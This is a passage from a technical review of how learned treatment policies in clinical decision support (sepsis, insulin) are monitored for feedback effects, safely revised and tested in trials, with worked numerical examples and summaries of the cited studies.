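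The chart can mislead if the expected risks are wrong. If staff start recording low-risk patients as high-risk, as in the earlier coding example, their expected death rate will be 35% when only 10% die under early treatment. Their better-than-expected survival would lower the chart's total and could hide harm to other patients. Re-estimating the expected risks from recent outcomes can also hide a deterioration, because the extra deaths raise the new estimates.

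A policy can also become outdated without any rise in deaths. In the earlier example of better fluid treatment, 66% of high-risk patients who wait survive. If the hospital treats every high-risk patient early, 65% survive, as expected, so the chart shows no change even though waiting is now slightly better. To discover this, the hospital needs outcomes from patients who waited.

### When clinicians follow the policy

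Those outcomes become scarce when clinicians adopt the advice. If clinicians follow the policy in a share *h* of decisions and keep to their old habits in the rest, the new behaviour policy is a mixture:

μ_new(a | s) = h × π(a | s) + (1 − h) × μ_old(a | s)

Here π is the policy in use and μ_old is the clinicians' earlier treatment pattern. The table shows what happens in 10,000 records when the policy treats only high-risk patients early.

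| Share of decisions that follow the policy | High-risk patients who wait | Low-risk patients treated early | Effective sample size for valuing "always treat early" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 1,400 | 2,439 |
| 80% | 300 | 280 | 561 |
| 95% | 75 | 70 | 142 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Impossible to estimate |

The 95% interval for survival among the 75 high-risk patients who wait extends about 11 percentage points either way, which is more than the benefit of early treatment. These patients are probably also unusual, as they would be after any large change in practice.

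Overlap between treated and untreated patients disappears fastest when an alarm triggers the treatment, because then no similar patient goes untreated. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a related problem that can arise when an analyst excludes patients who were treated later from the untreated comparison group. The remaining patients are often those who improved without help, so a treatment that corrects a problem looks less effective than it is.

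*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) warns that a recommendation system might also change care well beyond the decision it advises on, which would make later estimates of its value less reliable. For example, a doctor who expects the software to suggest a vasopressor might order less fluid beforehand.

Prediction models have a similar problem, and monitoring teams sometimes avoid it by studying only patients who did not receive the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if the recorded data explain who gets treated, or if any bias in that choice stays constant. But as clinicians come to trust a model more, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, so a fault can take longer to detect. The paper's CUSUM method raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic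 for a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The paper also advises using separate data for updating and monitoring.

### Harm that looks like success

In the earlier radiotherapy example, a model predicted short survival, doctors withheld treatment, and the prediction came true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can happen. Its results concern prediction models, but the sepsis example illustrates the mechanism.

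Suppose a hospital treats everyone early, and 90% of low-risk and 65% of high-risk patients survive. It then uses a survival model to reserve early treatment for patients with a good prognosis. Survival among high-risk patients falls to 55%, which means 300 more deaths per 10,000 patients across both groups. The gap between the groups has widened, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.73.

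Using a model can also help patients while lowering its measured accuracy. If the hospital had treated nobody early and then used the model to start treating high-risk patients, 300 more patients would survive, but the AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.71. A team that monitored only accuracy would keep using the model where it does harm and might stop using it where it helps.

Good calibration doesn't show that a policy still fits. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The proofs show that accuracy can mislead, but they don't establish how often it does.

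*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured how much a model's success can make it look worse than it is. In the simulation, alerts led clinicians to treat more patients and prevent the predicted events. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the model had not changed, but the share of true cases it appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low.

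Retraining can make a mistaken prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore doesn't offer them ECMO, they die, and the model retrained on those deaths predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

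Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of feedback with a model that predicted death in 31,269 intensive care records. When the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, resetting its threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 20%. Because some recorded deaths were false, the actual false positive rate kept rising, while the AUROC of a simple model stayed stable.

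With this feedback, a model that Adam and colleagues never updated did better than one they retrained every year, although retraining was much better without feedback. Retraining on only the latest year's data, which had worked best in Nestor and colleagues' study of changing records, was among the worst approaches. Performance declined more slowly when doctors only partly trusted the model. The simulation is a deliberate worst case because it assumes that every patient wrongly predicted to die does die if the doctor believes the prediction, which would rarely happen. It also concerns a prediction model rather than a treatment policy.

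New records can hide a treatment policy's mistakes by leaving out patients who were treated differently. Suppose a policy wrongly advises waiting with high-risk patients and every clinician complies. The predicted survival rate with waiting is 55%, and 55% of the patients survive. Retraining confirms that estimate, but the new records include no high-risk patients who were treated early, so the hospital can't learn from them that early treatment would raise survival to 65%.

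Adam and colleagues had the most success when they updated the model without the patients it had predicted would die. The equivalent for a treatment policy would be to discard every patient whose clinician followed its advice. That would leave only the overrides, which are a poor sample for learning how to treat ordinary patients.

### Logs, comparison groups and randomisation

The easiest remedy is a complete log. For each decision, the hospital should save the policy version, the inputs as the software received them, the recommendation, whether the clinician saw it, what the clinician ordered, and the dose the patient received. Wang and Baiocchi note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) that software can also record recommendations it does not display. The log should include patients for whom nobody opened the recommendation, because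 clinicians may consult an algorithm only for difficult cases. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues list this as one of the biases in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023).

A log helps distinguish decisions that the policy changed from those where the clinician already agreed with it. In the example where 80% of decisions follow the policy, clinicians treat 90% of high-risk patients early, but they would have treated half of them early without advice. Recording the reason for each override would also identify those made because of end-of-life care. But a log can't show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave.

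Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction for prediction models. They estimate how much the treatment reduces the outcome, multiply that by the change in how many patients receive it, and use the result to estimate how many events would have occurred without the model. The correction worked in simulations, but it requires the records to contain every confounder and allows only one yes-or-no prediction per patient. That second limit rules out a sepsis policy that gives advice every four hours.

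A comparison group keeps alternatives to the recommended treatments in use. Some clinicians, units or hospitals continue without the advice, while the software records what it would have recommended without showing it to them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to choose these clinicians at random, because comparing outcomes before and after the software is introduced also picks up every other change in care. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be outdated. A small, permanent comparison group would avoid setting up a new trial each time, but it would produce evidence slowly.

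Wang and Baiocchi explain why it is better to assign advice by clinician than by individual decision. A doctor who has seen the advice many times may treat the next patient differently even when the advice is hidden, either because the doctor has learned from it or because relying on it has weakened the doctor's own judgement. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this problem. In their design, some clinicians always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at staggered times. The algorithm has to stay fixed throughout, so revising it would mean restarting the comparison.

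Limited randomisation assigns treatment at random, but only where clinicians are undecided. The hospital knows each patient's probability of treatment, and unrecorded severity can't influence the assignment. If a hospital randomly assigned 300 of 3,000 high-risk patients to wait, it could estimate the benefit of early treatment to within about six percentage points. But if early treatment still raised survival by ten percentage points, about 30 more of those 300 patients would die than if all had been treated early. A hospital with good evidence of that benefit could not justify the experiment. Randomisation is more suitable for the patient states that Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy left to clinicians, or for the choice of later fluid in sepsis.

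Randomisation is open to serious objections. Ansari and colleagues argue that once clinicians depend on a tool and it becomes standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of resources. Adam and colleagues conclude that clinics would not accept randomisation, because clinicians would lose trust in a model that gave different answers for similar patients.

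The first objection assumes that the advice still helps, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. When informed clinicians disagree about which treatment is better, a state known as equipoise, neither group of patients receives care known to be inferior. Such patients already get different treatments depending on who is on duty, and randomisation lets the hospital learn from those differences. The second objection is weaker if the software displays a message that the options appear equal and that the choice is random. Clinicians must still be able to refuse, and the hospital needs ethical approval, whatever consent the study requires, and a rule for stopping early. These arguments don't justify withholding a treatment that good trials have shown to save lives.

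### No action, suspension or revision

An alarm should lead to an investigation before any retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), on software for examining tissue, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, suspension when safety is at risk, and a plan for returning to an earlier version. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), on reproductive medicine, also recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are unavailable. Suspension can also harm patients. In the two-group example, the policy saves 178 more patients per 10,000 than the clinicians do alone, so a false alarm that stopped it for 500 patients would result in about nine more deaths.

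A reasonable rule for a treatment policy is:

1. **Suspend first and investigate afterwards** if a required input is missing or wrong, if clinicians find a dangerous recommendation, or if deaths or complications cross the stop threshold. If the fault affects only one group, such as patients whose lactate results no longer arrive, suspend the policy for that group.
2. **Take no action beyond continued monitoring** if the investigation finds a harmless cause, outcomes remain within their limits, and the policy still compares well with current care. More low-risk patients would be a harmless cause for a policy that already treats the two risk groups correctly.
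3. **Revise the policy** if the change is likely to last, the policy has lost its advantage or will probably lose it, and the records include enough patients who received the alternatives. If a data feed is broken, repair the feed instead. If the alternatives are missing from the records, collect that evidence before retraining, and keep the policy suspended in the meantime if there are signs of harm.

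## How can a replacement be learned that is unlikely to be worse?

Developers usually retrain a treatment policy to choose the treatment with the highest estimated value in each patient state. In states with few records, the software has often overestimated that treatment's value. Safer methods give up some possible improvement to reduce this risk. They limit which treatments the new policy may choose, or test the finished policy and keep the old one if it fails. All of them learn from past patients, so each is vulnerable to some kind of shift.

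### Penalising rarely used treatments

Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the steroid, GLUCOSE and coronary policies, adds a penalty during training that lowers the value of poorly supported actions. For a single decision, the values settle at

Q(s, a) = average recorded reward − α × [p(a | s) / μ(a | s) − 1]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and μ is the probability that clinicians choose the action. The software calculates p from the Q-values. When two treatments have similar Q-values, p is about one half for each. A treatment that half of similar patients received then has no penalty, while one that 5% received has its Q-value lowered by 9α.

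If survival counts as 1 and α is 0.02, a treatment needs this much of a lead over the alternative before the policy will choose it:

| Share of similar patients who received the treatment | Lead needed in survival |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 20% | 3.8 points |
| 5% | 19 points |

In the two-group sepsis example, early vasopressors raise survival among high-risk patients by 10 percentage points. The policy would recommend early vasopressors for these patients if clinicians had given them to half of the group, but not if they had given them to only 5%. More records of the same kind would not help unless the developers also lowered α, because the penalty depends on the share of patients treated, not the number.

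A large enough penalty keeps a policy's estimated value below its true value, provided patients still respond to treatment as they did in the records. But a policy with a cautious estimate can still be worse than the one it replaces. A shift in clinical practice also changes which treatments count as rare. Once clinicians treat 95% of high-risk patients early, waiting needs the 19-point lead to be recommended, so a retrained policy would miss a modest improvement in the results of waiting.

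Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, instead bases the penalty on the average distance from a combination of state and treatment to its ten nearest neighbours in the records. The penalty grows with distance, and the closest 30% of combinations have none. Wanjari scales each distance by the typical distances in the same records, so the penalty depends on how unusual a combination is compared with the rest of the data, and collecting more records of every kind would leave it about the same. On MIMIC-III sepsis records, the penalised policy agreed with clinicians on 64.2% of decisions, compared with 68.7% for the same algorithm without the penalty. The penalised policy scored slightly above the clinicians' choices, and the unpenalised one slightly below. But both scores come from the policies' own Q-values, which the stroke audit found unreliable, so they are weak evidence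 of better care.

### Keeping the current policy where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler rule:

1. Count the records for each combination of state and treatment.
2. If the count is below a threshold, copy the current policy's probability of that treatment.
3. Give the remaining probability to the treatment with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.
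4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose 200 similar patients received one of four vasopressor doses, and the threshold is 20 records.

| Dose | Patients | Survived | Current policy | Ordinary retraining | Baseline bootstrapping | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 80 | 65% | 40% | 0% | 90% | 98% |
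| High | 16 | 38% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Very high | 4 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Ordinary retraining would give everyone the very high dose because all four patients who received it survived. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the use of the two rare doses unchanged and moves everyone else to the low dose. The looser variant can use a rare treatment less often than before, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues proved a guarantee only for the stricter version, but the looser one was safer in their simulations and usually performed better.

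It would be sensible for a hospital to recommend the low dose and let clinicians choose a rarer one when they see a need for it. The hospital should not use these probabilities to assign doses at random. Clinicians probably had reasons for giving four patients a very high dose, and software that picked 2% of patients at random would ignore those reasons.

The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the current one's:

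ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

N is the threshold, S the number of states, A the number of treatments, and V the largest possible return. The AI Clinician has 750 states, 25 treatments, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of ±100. The threshold would have to be about 430 billion records to bring the first part of the formula down to about one percentage point of survival with 95% confidence. Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and a follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used 10 in its experiments. At a threshold of 10, the formula does not rule out any outcome for a policy like the AI Clinician. The method is still a sensible precaution, but the support for it comes from simulations rather than from the proof.

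*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends the method to several rewards and applies it to fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. The new policy must do at least as well as the current one on each reward separately. This requirement would address Murray and colleagues' objection to the single reward used to learn the OVISS vasopressin rule.

Baseline bootstrapping assumes that the old records still describe how patients respond to treatment, and that each state still describes the same kind of patient. It would fail under the earlier coding change, which put low-risk patients in the high-risk group. Both treatments had well over 1,000 records in that group, so the method would use the false estimate that early treatment lowers survival and switch everyone to waiting.

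### Testing a candidate before accepting it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use one fifth of the records to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The acceptance rule is:

**Accept the candidate if the lower confidence limit on its value is at least the current policy's value. Otherwise, keep the current policy.**

With importance sampling and a t-test, the lower limit is

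L = X̄ − t × s / √n

X̄ is the average weighted return in the test records, s is its standard deviation across patients, and n is the number of patients. For 95% confidence in a large sample, t is about 1.645. Thomas and colleagues also give a stricter limit that doesn't assume the average follows a normal distribution, and a third limit based on resampling the records.

In the two-group example, the current policy is the clinicians' own decisions, which give 82.12% survival. In the table, each estimate is assumed to equal the true value.

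| Candidate | Test patients | Estimated survival | Type of limit | Lower limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only high-risk patients early | 8,000 | 83.9% | t-test | 82.6% | Accept |
| Treat only high-risk patients early | 8,000 | 83.9% | Strict | 81.5% | Keep current |
| Treat only high-risk patients early | 3,200 | 83.9% | t-test | 81.9% | Keep current |
| Always treat early | 8,000 | 82.5% | t-test | 79.4% | Keep current |

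The estimate varies across real samples, so the better policy would pass the t-test about 73% of the time with 8,000 test patients and 42% of the time with 3,200. When a policy fails the test, the cause is often too little data rather than a bad policy.

The current policy's 82.12% is also an estimate, so a better test subtracts each patient's actual outcome from their weighted outcome and puts a lower limit on the average difference. With 8,000 patients, that limit is a gain of 0.7 points, compared with the 0.5-point gap between 82.6% and 82.12%.

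Sepsis policies make many decisions per patient, so the lower limit falls far below the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data this kind of test needs grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With an effective sample size of two or three patients, the test would almost always keep the current policy, which is safe only if that policy still works. Thomas and colleagues can make a replacement more likely to be accepted by searching only mixtures of the current policy and a new one, but this also limits the possible gain. Pei and colleagues used a similar blend in Beijing.

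The test assumes correct treatment probabilities, no unmeasured confounding and a future that resembles the past. If the population shifts, the test's result can be wrong for the new patients even if it was right for the old ones. For example, a large enough test on the original mix of patients would accept "always treat early", which does worse than the clinicians once 90% of patients are low-risk.

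### Limiting the states that patients reach

A policy can choose a common treatment at every step and still bring patients into states that clinicians rarely saw. For example, several ordinary doses of fluid in a row can add up to an unusual total. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit both the treatments and the states that follow from them. Their method, OGSRL, has three steps:

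1. Train a classifier, the "guardian", to recognise combinations of state and treatment that are common in the records.
2. Build a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar past patients.
3. Search in the simulator for the policy with the highest reward, subject to a limit on how often patients leave the common region and limits on dangerous measurements.

The limit on leaving the region caps the average number of steps patients spend outside it. If that average is no more than 0.05, at most 5% of patients can ever leave. The limits on dangerous measurements apply to oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kg per hour.

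Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 MIMIC-III stays, with four-hour steps and a reward that rises as the SOFA score falls.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with the guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| OGSRL without the guardian | Under 0.01% | No usable estimate |
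| OGSRL | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The guardian matters when a policy learns inside a simulator. Without it, the policy's doses almost never resembled the clinicians'. But the fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% is not a credible forecast for patients. Yan and colleagues estimated it with the same type of simulator they used for training, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would also score well in the test. The simulation covers only about three days, so a death on day five would count as survival. The policy also chooses vasopressor doses, even though its 13 inputs include neither blood pressure nor lactate.

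The theoretical guarantee is that, given enough data, patients will probably stay within the common region for a set number of steps. It applies to a polynomial classifier, while the experiments used a faster approximation. It fails if the response to treatment changes, because a combination can remain common in the old records after its effects have changed. The guardian works only during training, so it can't stop the policy from giving advice for a new type of patient unless the hospital also runs the classifier on live data.

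### Preparing for patients who have not arrived yet

Worst-case learning scores a policy by its result in the least favourable population that developers consider plausible. Suppose a hospital does not record patients' risk, so its policy must either treat all patients early or have them all wait. Suppose also that the share of low-risk patients could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

| Low-risk share | Survival if everyone is treated early | Survival if everyone waits |
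|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 88.3% |

Early treatment has better worst-case survival than waiting, 77.5% against 73.5%. But if the hospital currently waits with everyone, switching could lower survival by 0.8 points. To find a replacement that is unlikely to be worse, developers should examine the worst-case difference in survival between the new policy and the current one. Comparing each policy's worst-case survival mainly prepares the hospital for sicker patients.

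*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) combines worst-case learning with doubly robust estimation for single decisions. The method covers every population within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A limit of about 0.12 is just large enough to include the shift from 70% to 90% low-risk patients, but it also allows survival within each risk group to change. As a result, the worst-case estimate for "always treat early" falls from 82.5% to about 62%.

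With a yes-or-no reward such as survival, this method lowers every policy's estimate without changing the ranking, so it selects the same policy as ordinary learning. It can select a different policy when the reward has several levels, as with a disability score. Its guarantee holds only if the future population lies within the chosen limit, and old records can't show whether the limit is wide enough.

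Developers can instead look for a trend. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past period, forecasts its future performance, and returns to a known safe policy unless the forecast is convincingly better. Suppose the low-risk share rises by five percentage points a year, from 60% to 75% over four years. The lead of "always treat early" over the clinicians falls from 1.04 points to 0.71, 0.38 and 0.05. Its lead averages about 0.5 points over the four years, but if the trend continues, it will do about 0.3 points worse than the clinicians next year.

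The paper tests its method in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity and other characteristics move back and forth between two settings. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, but a new guideline or coding rule can cause a sudden jump that a trend from earlier years would not predict.

### Gradual decline through repeated updates

A hospital may accept a new version that is slightly worse on one measure because it is cheaper or needs fewer inputs. If the hospital allows each update to be one point worse than the version before, it can lose ten points over ten updates without breaking its rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

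Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that a worse one passes by chance. If ten worse candidates each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests in high-confidence improvement share training data, so they are not independent. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives a limit that doesn't require independence. The chance that at least one worse candidate passes is at most the number of tests times the error rate, which is 50% here. The original paper wrongly gave the limit as twice the error rate, regardless of the number of updates.

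Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules for diagnostic software. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. In another, the proposals had long periods of improvement and decline. A new version could be up to five points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. The table gives the final specificity; the sensitivity results were almost the same.

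| Approval rule | Steadily worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed the software to get steadily worse. Comparing it with the original release prevented most of this decline but still let the software lose later improvements. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems.

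A candidate treatment policy should be compared with the original policy re-evaluated on current patients, not with the original policy's old score. If more low-risk patients arrive, survival rises even if the policy is no better, so almost any candidate could beat the old score.

An error budget limits the total chance of a bad approval across many tests. To keep it at 5% over ten tests, a hospital could allow 0.5% for each. But with 8,000 test patients, the better policy in the two-group example would then pass only about 38% of the time, instead of 73%. Feng and colleagues reduce this drop by limiting errors within a moving window, so the budget becomes available again as old tests leave the window. This keeps approvals possible but does not limit the total number of errors over the software's lifetime.

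After seeing the results of one test, developers can design the next version to do well on the same patients. Fresh test data avoid this problem. Thomas and colleagues still preferred to reuse test records in their simulations and online advertising tests because the growing sample seemed worth the small bias. Hospitals have more reason to be careful, since the people designing a revision usually know where the last one failed. Feng and colleagues test each new version only on data collected after its developers proposed it. A hospital that does the same may have to wait months or years between revisions, but each result will be easier to trust.

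None of these rules works well if the ranking of versions keeps changing. In a simulation where it did, the rule with the error budget ended at 63.2% specificity, while keeping the original version would have given 77.2%. Feng and colleagues also excluded software that prescribes treatment. The same rules would need more data and make more mistakes there, because the value of a treatment policy has to be estimated from patients who were often treated differently, whereas sensitivity and specificity can be measured directly once the diagnosis is known.

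### Automatic updates or locked versions?

A locked version stays the same until someone releases another, so its test results apply to the software clinicians are using, but it can't respond to a shift. An automatic system can respond quickly, but each update may do harm.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built an automatic system. It starts from a policy trained on past data and compares five models' estimates of each treatment's value. When the estimates differ too much, it sends the case to an expert to label. After every 20 expert labels, it runs a short round of training. Fixed rules block treatments that conflict with a patient's vital signs or other drugs.

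Qin and colleagues tested the system on artificial patients who suddenly became about 22 years older. It consulted a simulated expert at 13% of steps, updated itself 80 times and passed every safety check, as did the four algorithms they compared it with. For this test, they reported response times and the number of updates but not patients' outcomes, so the results do not show that updating helped the older patients. The updates also did not each have to pass a test against the previous version. Even with such a test, if all 80 updates were worse and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one passed.

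Frequent updates also need frequent feedback. A system can learn within hours from blood pressure or glucose, but not from 90-day survival, so rapid updating favours treatments that improve short-term measurements. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, retraining on records that the software had already influenced could be worse than never updating.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes a method for updating prediction models. It uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates, and it can withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. When performance drops often, it withholds more predictions and approves fewer updates. The average loss stays close to the penalty, provided that the population changes only by a limited amount at each step. The method also needs the correct answer for every patient it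 learns from, so Feng excludes models that predict treatment effects.

On present evidence, locked versions are the better choice for treatment policies. Developers can retrain candidates as often as they like and release one only after it has outperformed both the original and the current version on new patients. Automatically withholding advice is easier to justify than automatically changing it. If a patient is unlike those in the records, or a required input is missing, the software can leave the decision to the clinician without waiting for a new version.

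## What have trials with patients shown, and what should test a revision?

Very few learned treatment policies have guided the care of real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. In 45 of them, researchers evaluated the policy only on past records. In two they used a simulator, and in three they ran a trial with people. Those trials tested insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital programme for incontinence after prostate surgery, but none concerned sepsis.

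### An insulin policy reaches the ward

Wang and colleagues developed the insulin policy, RL-DITR, from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, and the other chooses the doses. The dosing part learned partly by practising on these predictions and partly by copying doctors, which keeps its doses within a normal range.

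Researchers tested the policy in stages. First, an expert panel set reference doses for 40 past patients. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. For 45 patients at another hospital, a panel that didn't know who had written each plan preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of comparisons. Endocrinologists then judged the policy's advice at the bedside of 20 patients. By a second review at least two weeks later, they were adopting 77.5% of its plans.

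Sixteen patients received doses based on the policy for five days, and doctors accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. No patient had severe low blood sugar, but with only 16 patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy. These patients were in hospital because their glucose was too high, and they would probably have improved under any attentive care. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trial of different software in 23 patients, whose glucose also fell, from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over about a week.

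### A randomised trial, but of a different kind of system

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) later tested that other software, iNCDSS, in a randomised trial of 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, 75 patients received insulin doses based on the software's advice, which doctors checked each morning. Three senior endocrinologists chose the doses for the other 74. Patients didn't know which group they were in.

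The trial tested whether the software was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the doctors by more than a margin chosen in advance, which was six percentage points of time in the target glucose range. Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in range, against 73.6% in the doctors' group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points. Its lower end was above −6, so the software met the test for non-inferiority. No patient in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

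The result is good evidence for those five days, but the trial had less statistical power than planned. Ying and colleagues had expected a standard deviation of 12 points in time in range, but it was about 16.6. With that much variation, software exactly as good as the doctors would have passed only about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. The three comparison doctors also co-authored the study and knew which patients they were treating. The trial excluded patients having surgery and did not study those whose glucose was high because of acute illness or steroids, so it provides little evidence about intensive care.

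Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested something close to the software's own doses. A hospital whose doctors reject much of the advice could get quite different results.

The two insulin systems are easy to confuse because several researchers worked on both, but they learn in different ways. According to Chen and colleagues, iNCDSS predicts insulin doses using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on 3,275 patients. It is a learned treatment policy in the broad sense, but it has no reward and does not search for doses that lead to better outcomes. Software that imitates doctors well should perform about as well as they do. The trial supports this, but it does not show that a policy is safe when it departs from doctors' choices to increase a reward. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted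 Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, also warns that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of computation.

### How far have sepsis policies got?

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials published up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five of the trials tested AI, and eight of the ten improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration. Only two reported lower mortality. One tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system, and neither type of software chooses doses.

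A more recent trial, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used generative AI to review patients' records at discharge and give feedback to emergency doctors. The feedback could change how those doctors treat later patients, but the AI did not recommend treatment for current patients. Nguyen and colleagues still describe most of the evidence for AI in fluid dosing as retrospective.

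There has been some progress towards a trial of the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues built part of a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They used the AMLAS method, which links each hazard to a requirement and to evidence that the system meets it. With clinical experts, they chose four hazardous decisions, which they later penalised in retraining. The table lists these decisions and how often clinicians had made each one.

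| Hazardous decision | Times patients were at risk | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

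The retrained AI Clinician made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians did, or about 2.6 fewer per 1,000 decisions. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because Festor and colleagues counted the decisions in the same records they had used for training and did not test whether the hazardous ones led to worse outcomes. Almost three quarters of the clinicians' hazardous decisions were of the first type. Clinicians made these more often for patients with milder organ failure and low lactate, perhaps because they tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise doing well. The list may be the most useful product of the work, since developers can run every new version through the same four tests.

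Festor and colleagues left hospital testing for later. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two National Health Service trusts while hiding its advice from the doctors on duty. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* adds that off-duty doctors reviewed the XP1 patient data in batches. In XP2, the next study, the system was to run live at the bedside in four intensive care units, as preparation for a large randomised trial. The registry entry for XP2, which the college last updated in February 2023, lists the study as not yet enrolling and expected to finish that June.

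A randomised trial matters here because observational studies have disagreed about whether to start vasopressors early, a question close to the one the AI Clinician is designed to answer. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* attributes the disagreement mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions. It also reports that two sufficiently large randomised trials found no survival benefit from starting vasopressors early in all patients. A policy that chose the right patients for early treatment could still help, but those trials did not test such a policy.

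### Five steps for testing a revision

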